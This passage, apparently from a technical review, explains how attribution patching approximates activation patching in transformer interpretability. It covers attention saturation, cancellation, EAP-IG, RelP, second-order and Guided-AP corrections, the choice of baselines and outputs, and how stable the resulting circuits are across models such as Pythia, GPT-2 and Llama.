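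One source of error is saturation in attention. An attention head compares a list of numbers from the current word, called the query, with a list from each earlier word, called a key. A softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights. With two earlier words, the weight on the first is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. If that difference is 6, the weight is 0.998 and its slope is 0.0025. If a replacement query changes the difference to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88, but the gradient estimate is −8 × 0.0025, or −0.02.

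The correction computes this one step exactly. It calculates the attention weights that the replacement query or key would produce and multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient of the output with respect to them. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1, an error of 11 percent, the estimated total is 0 and the component ranks last. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and then averages the absolute estimates. In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect passes through a single later layer, blocking that layer gives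 an estimate of 1. The other estimates are all 0, and the GradDrop score is 1/11, or about 0.09. The component's score is no longer zero, but GradDrop takes 12 backward passes and doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

AtP\* combines the two repairs. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the most important components. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* found important components that plain attribution patching had missed. The attention repair accounted for most of the improvement in one test on factual recall. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because whether two effects cancel depends on the prompt.

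Their evidence that cancellation caused the worst misses among neurons is weaker. They highlight three neurons that GradDrop recovered. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

### Averaging along the path

Another fix, based on Integrated Gradients, is to average the gradient over values between the original and the replacement. Researchers can do this for one component at a time or for all components together, but the two versions estimate different quantities.

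Moving one component to its replacement value in enough steps, while everything else keeps its original value, gives the exact effect of replacing that component. But each component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, so a typical task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor.

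EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) changes all components at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the method as multiplying each component's change by the gradient averaged over points on the straight line between the two inputs. The same set of steps covers the whole model, so the computation is manageable at any model size. Researchers mostly use EAP-IG to find circuits, which are small sets of components and connections meant to account for one behaviour.

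Moving all the components together mixes their interactions into the scores. In the product x1·x2 at (1, 1), replacing either factor with 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of −1. Along the shared path, both slopes fall steadily from 1 to 0, so EAP-IG gives each factor −0.5. These scores divide the total change fairly, but they mispredict the effect of replacing just one factor. Plain attribution patching gives the correct effect of −1 for each.

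*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) lists three versions of EAP-IG. One interpolates between the inputs, another interpolates between the internal values, and a third averages only the gradients at the two endpoints. A report that gives only the name "EAP-IG" therefore doesn't identify which version was used.

### Changed propagation rules

Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. It implements most of the propagation rules by holding part of a calculation constant during the backward pass: the attention weights, the factor by which a normalisation layer rescales its input, and the proportion of its input that an activation function lets through. Where a model multiplies two values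 computed from the same input, RelP halves the derivative.

The function u·u at u = 1 shows the reason for halving. Replacing u with 0 changes the output by −1. The gradient is 2, which gives an estimate of −2, and halving it gives the correct −1. But if u is replaced with 2, the true change is 3, and halving makes the estimate worse by reducing it from 2 to 1. In the two-feature example, RelP gives x1 an estimate of 0, as layer-wise relevance propagation does.

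The new rules did much better in real models than these small cases suggest. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs from the names test, using eight models. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and for the residual stream, the running total to which every head and MLP block adds its output. RelP needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching, so there is little reason to prefer the plain gradient for those components. However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimated sizes are correct, since a method that reported double every measured effect would also have a correlation of 1.

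### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang ask how large the error of an individual estimate is likely to be. Let δ = a′ − a be the change in a component's value. The error splits into two parts:

effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component, so the first part measures how the slope changes in the direction of the replacement. If the component is a single number, this part is half the second derivative times the squared change. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the change, so the first part is much larger than the remainder when the change is small.

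A program can compute the first part without building the matrix by finding the gradient, multiplying it by δ and differentiating the result again, which takes one more backward pass. Adding this part to the estimate gives the second-order correction. On Pythia-410M, the whole calculation took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching alone.

The quantity also provides a warning. The reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

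R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|.

At R = 1, the correction is as large as the estimate and could cancel or double it. In the SoftPlus version of the two-feature example, R is about 5, so the score correctly flags x1 even though the correction barely improves the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It also flagged 40 percent of all components, and only 36 percent of those had errors that large. The score is therefore good enough for choosing which estimates to check, but too crude for deciding which to discard.

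A correction that needs less computation would use only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network's response was between 2 and 66 times as large as this local curvature in three model families, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with the local curvature produced errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction. Most of the error therefore comes from how the rest of the network responds to the changed value. This helps to explain why corrections designed for one kind of unit remove less of the error. On the attention heads of Pythia-410M, AtP\* cut the median error from 4.4 to 2.9 percent, and the second-order correction cut it to 1.0 percent.

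A single correction can overshoot when the replacement is far from the original value, because the curvature may change between the two. The multi-step version divides the change into K equal steps and recomputes the slope and curvature at each. For a smooth function, the upper bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K², but this bound doesn't hold for functions with kinks. With five steps in the original two-feature example, the slopes are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the estimate is −0.8.

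The tests covered five model families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1), with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were the names test, completing a fact, and completing a span of years with a later year than the first. The main measure was the average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Path average for each head, 10 steps |
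|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |

With Llama-3.1-8B, five correction steps cut the error by 82 percent on the names test but by only 8 percent on factual prompts. With Pythia-410M on the names test, the one-step correction more than doubled the error because the replacements were too far away for a single step. With equal numbers of backward passes, five correction steps and ten path steps were statistically tied on seven of nine smaller tasks, and the correction was better on the other two.

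The errors in the last column should approach zero as the steps become finer, because averaging the gradient along a head's own path must converge to the measured effect. But for Pythia-410M on the names test, the error was 17.3 percent with 10 steps and 18.5 percent with 35, so too few steps can't easily explain it. A mismatch between the path and the intervention used as the reference is more likely, and may also explain the large errors on factual prompts. If so, no correction for curvature can remove these errors.

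Zhang and Wang describe keeping the correction practical in large models by computing one second-order product for all components together and reading off each component's part. However, this brings interactions between components back into the estimates. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), with 0 as the replacement for both factors, it adds 0.5 to each estimate and turns the correct −1 into −0.5. Correcting each factor separately would add nothing. Since the correction reduced errors in nearly every test, such interactions probably didn't dominate there.

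Better estimates can change which components a researcher finds. One head in GPT-2 detects repeated words, and its measured effect on the names test is 0.765, the seventh largest among 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Attribution patching found 95 percent of the true top 20 heads on this task, and the corrected estimates found all of them.

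The comparison here also depends on how error is measured. GIM, which changes how gradients flow back through the softmax, cut the median error over all heads of Pythia-410M by 41 percent on one set of prompts. But on the five most important heads, it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 tests. Error on those heads matters more than the median error when the goal is a shortlist of important heads.

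### Correcting the rest from a few measurements

Each exact measurement also reveals the error in the gradient estimate for that component. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which uses those errors to correct the estimates for unmeasured components.

On a single prompt, the estimates for many components have errors of the same sign. Guided-AP sorts the components by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and measures a small sample from each. It adds the median error of the sample to every unmeasured estimate, then uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. If the sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.40, it would add 0.03. The mean, 0.106, would be too large for most components.

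Zhang and colleagues tested Guided-AP on the MLP neurons of three models, with 256 exact measurements per layer. The baseline used the same computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates and left the other estimates unchanged. Compared with this baseline, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent on Gemma-2-9B, 11 to 24 percent on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18 percent on Qwen3-32B. On Gemma, it was also more accurate than the second-order corrections and the path average at the settings they tried.

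The sample has to represent the components that remain. Taking the shift from the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on two of the three Gemma tasks. The speed advantage depends on the task. On Gemma's names test, Guided-AP reached an average error of 1 percent of the measured effects 7.9 times faster than measurement alone. Measurement alone was faster for subject–verb agreement, and Guided-AP did not reach that error level on factual prompts.

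These gains are more in the estimated sizes of effects than in their order. Adding the same number to the estimate for every unmeasured component can't change the signed order of those components. Both approaches also already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the gains matter little to a researcher who only needs to identify those.

Guided-AP can also measure each component's typical error on some prompts and use it to correct the component's estimated average effect on others. For factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75 to 79 percent in two models, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. But it raised the error by 52 percent for Qwen2.5 on the names test. Components were more likely to be measured on calibration prompts where their estimates were large, and their errors there weren't typical of other prompts. Where the correction helped, it took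 between 500 and 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the calibration had used, so it suits only analyses of many prompts.

### Choices that remain when the measurement is exact

Activation patching measures the effect of a replacement exactly, without the gradient's error, but the result depends on the chosen replacement value, which serves as a baseline. In the two-feature example, replacing x1 = 2 with 0 changes the output by −1, and replacing it with 0.5, its value on some contrasting prompt, changes the output by −0.5. If the average value of x1 over many prompts is 1.2, replacing x1 with that average has no effect.

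Kramár and colleagues replace a component's values with those the model produces on a contrasting prompt, and their definition excludes zeros and averages. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) accept zero for units in sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a long list of mostly zero values. They consider it unprincipled to set a neuron to zero, but a sparse autoencoder unit is zero unless it moves the layer's activity away from its average, so zero does represent absence there. The choice of replacement also affects how accurate the gradient estimate is. For the attention heads of Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 7.4 percent when the contrasting prompt had one random word, 16.1 percent with values from an unrelated prompt and 18.3 percent with zeros.

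Researchers must also choose which prompt to run. Some insert a value from the contrasting run into the original run, and others do the reverse. For example, the output might be x1·x2, with both factors equal to 1 in the original run and 0 in the contrasting run. Inserting a 0 for either factor into the original run changes the output by −1, which suggests that both factors are essential. Inserting a 1 for either factor into the contrasting run leaves the output at 0 because the other factor is still 0, which suggests that neither factor matters.

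The choice of output can reverse the sign of an exact effect. In the earlier example with two classes, setting x2 to zero lowers the first class's logit but raises its probability. Kramár and colleagues use the log-probability of the correct word. They note that using a difference between two logits could make attribution patching look better than it is, because the difference avoids the final softmax. They also note that the difference depends on a particular wrong answer, which may mean little if the text has several plausible continuations. The choice of output also affects the gradient's accuracy. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured an error of 33 percent for the raw logit and 41 percent for the log-probability.

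### Different settings, different circuits

To turn scores into a circuit, a researcher combines them over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring connections. Méloux and colleagues varied the settings for this procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On the task of completing a span of years, EAP-IG selected 28 connections when it used average values as replacements. When it used values from contrasting prompts instead, it selected 16, all among the 28. When the researchers also took the median of the prompts' scores instead of the sum, it selected 10, only three of which were among the 28. The circuits with 28 and 10 connections reproduced the model about equally well, giving the same answer on 81 and 80 percent of prompts, so agreement with the model's answers couldn't settle which circuit was right.

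The results for the names test look worse but are less informative. Two of the circuits, with six and nine connections, shared one connection. But every circuit in that comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so none described the model well.

The choice of gradient method can change a circuit more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and RelP to find circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. They measured overlap by dividing the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, so two circuits of 20 components would share seven or eight. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. In the two Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. The overlap doesn't show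 which method is closer to the measured effects, but it does show that a list of "the components that do addition" depends partly on the method used to find them.

The size of the components studied also affects whether a model seems to reuse general machinery or to have specialised parts for each task. With EAP-IG, 89 percent of the heads and MLP blocks in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples of the same task, compared with 4 percent of single neurons. But when Li and Subramani set whole circuits to zero, removing a task's own heads and blocks reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's, which suggests general machinery. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, which suggests specialised parts.

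Even with every setting fixed, importance scores vary from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every connection on each prompt and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. This variation comes from the model itself, since a connection can matter more for one sentence than for another. For gradient estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, and the extra variation comes from the approximation.

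They then resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement and searched for a circuit each time. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. With paraphrased prompts, the average was 0.80, but it excludes one of the tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.
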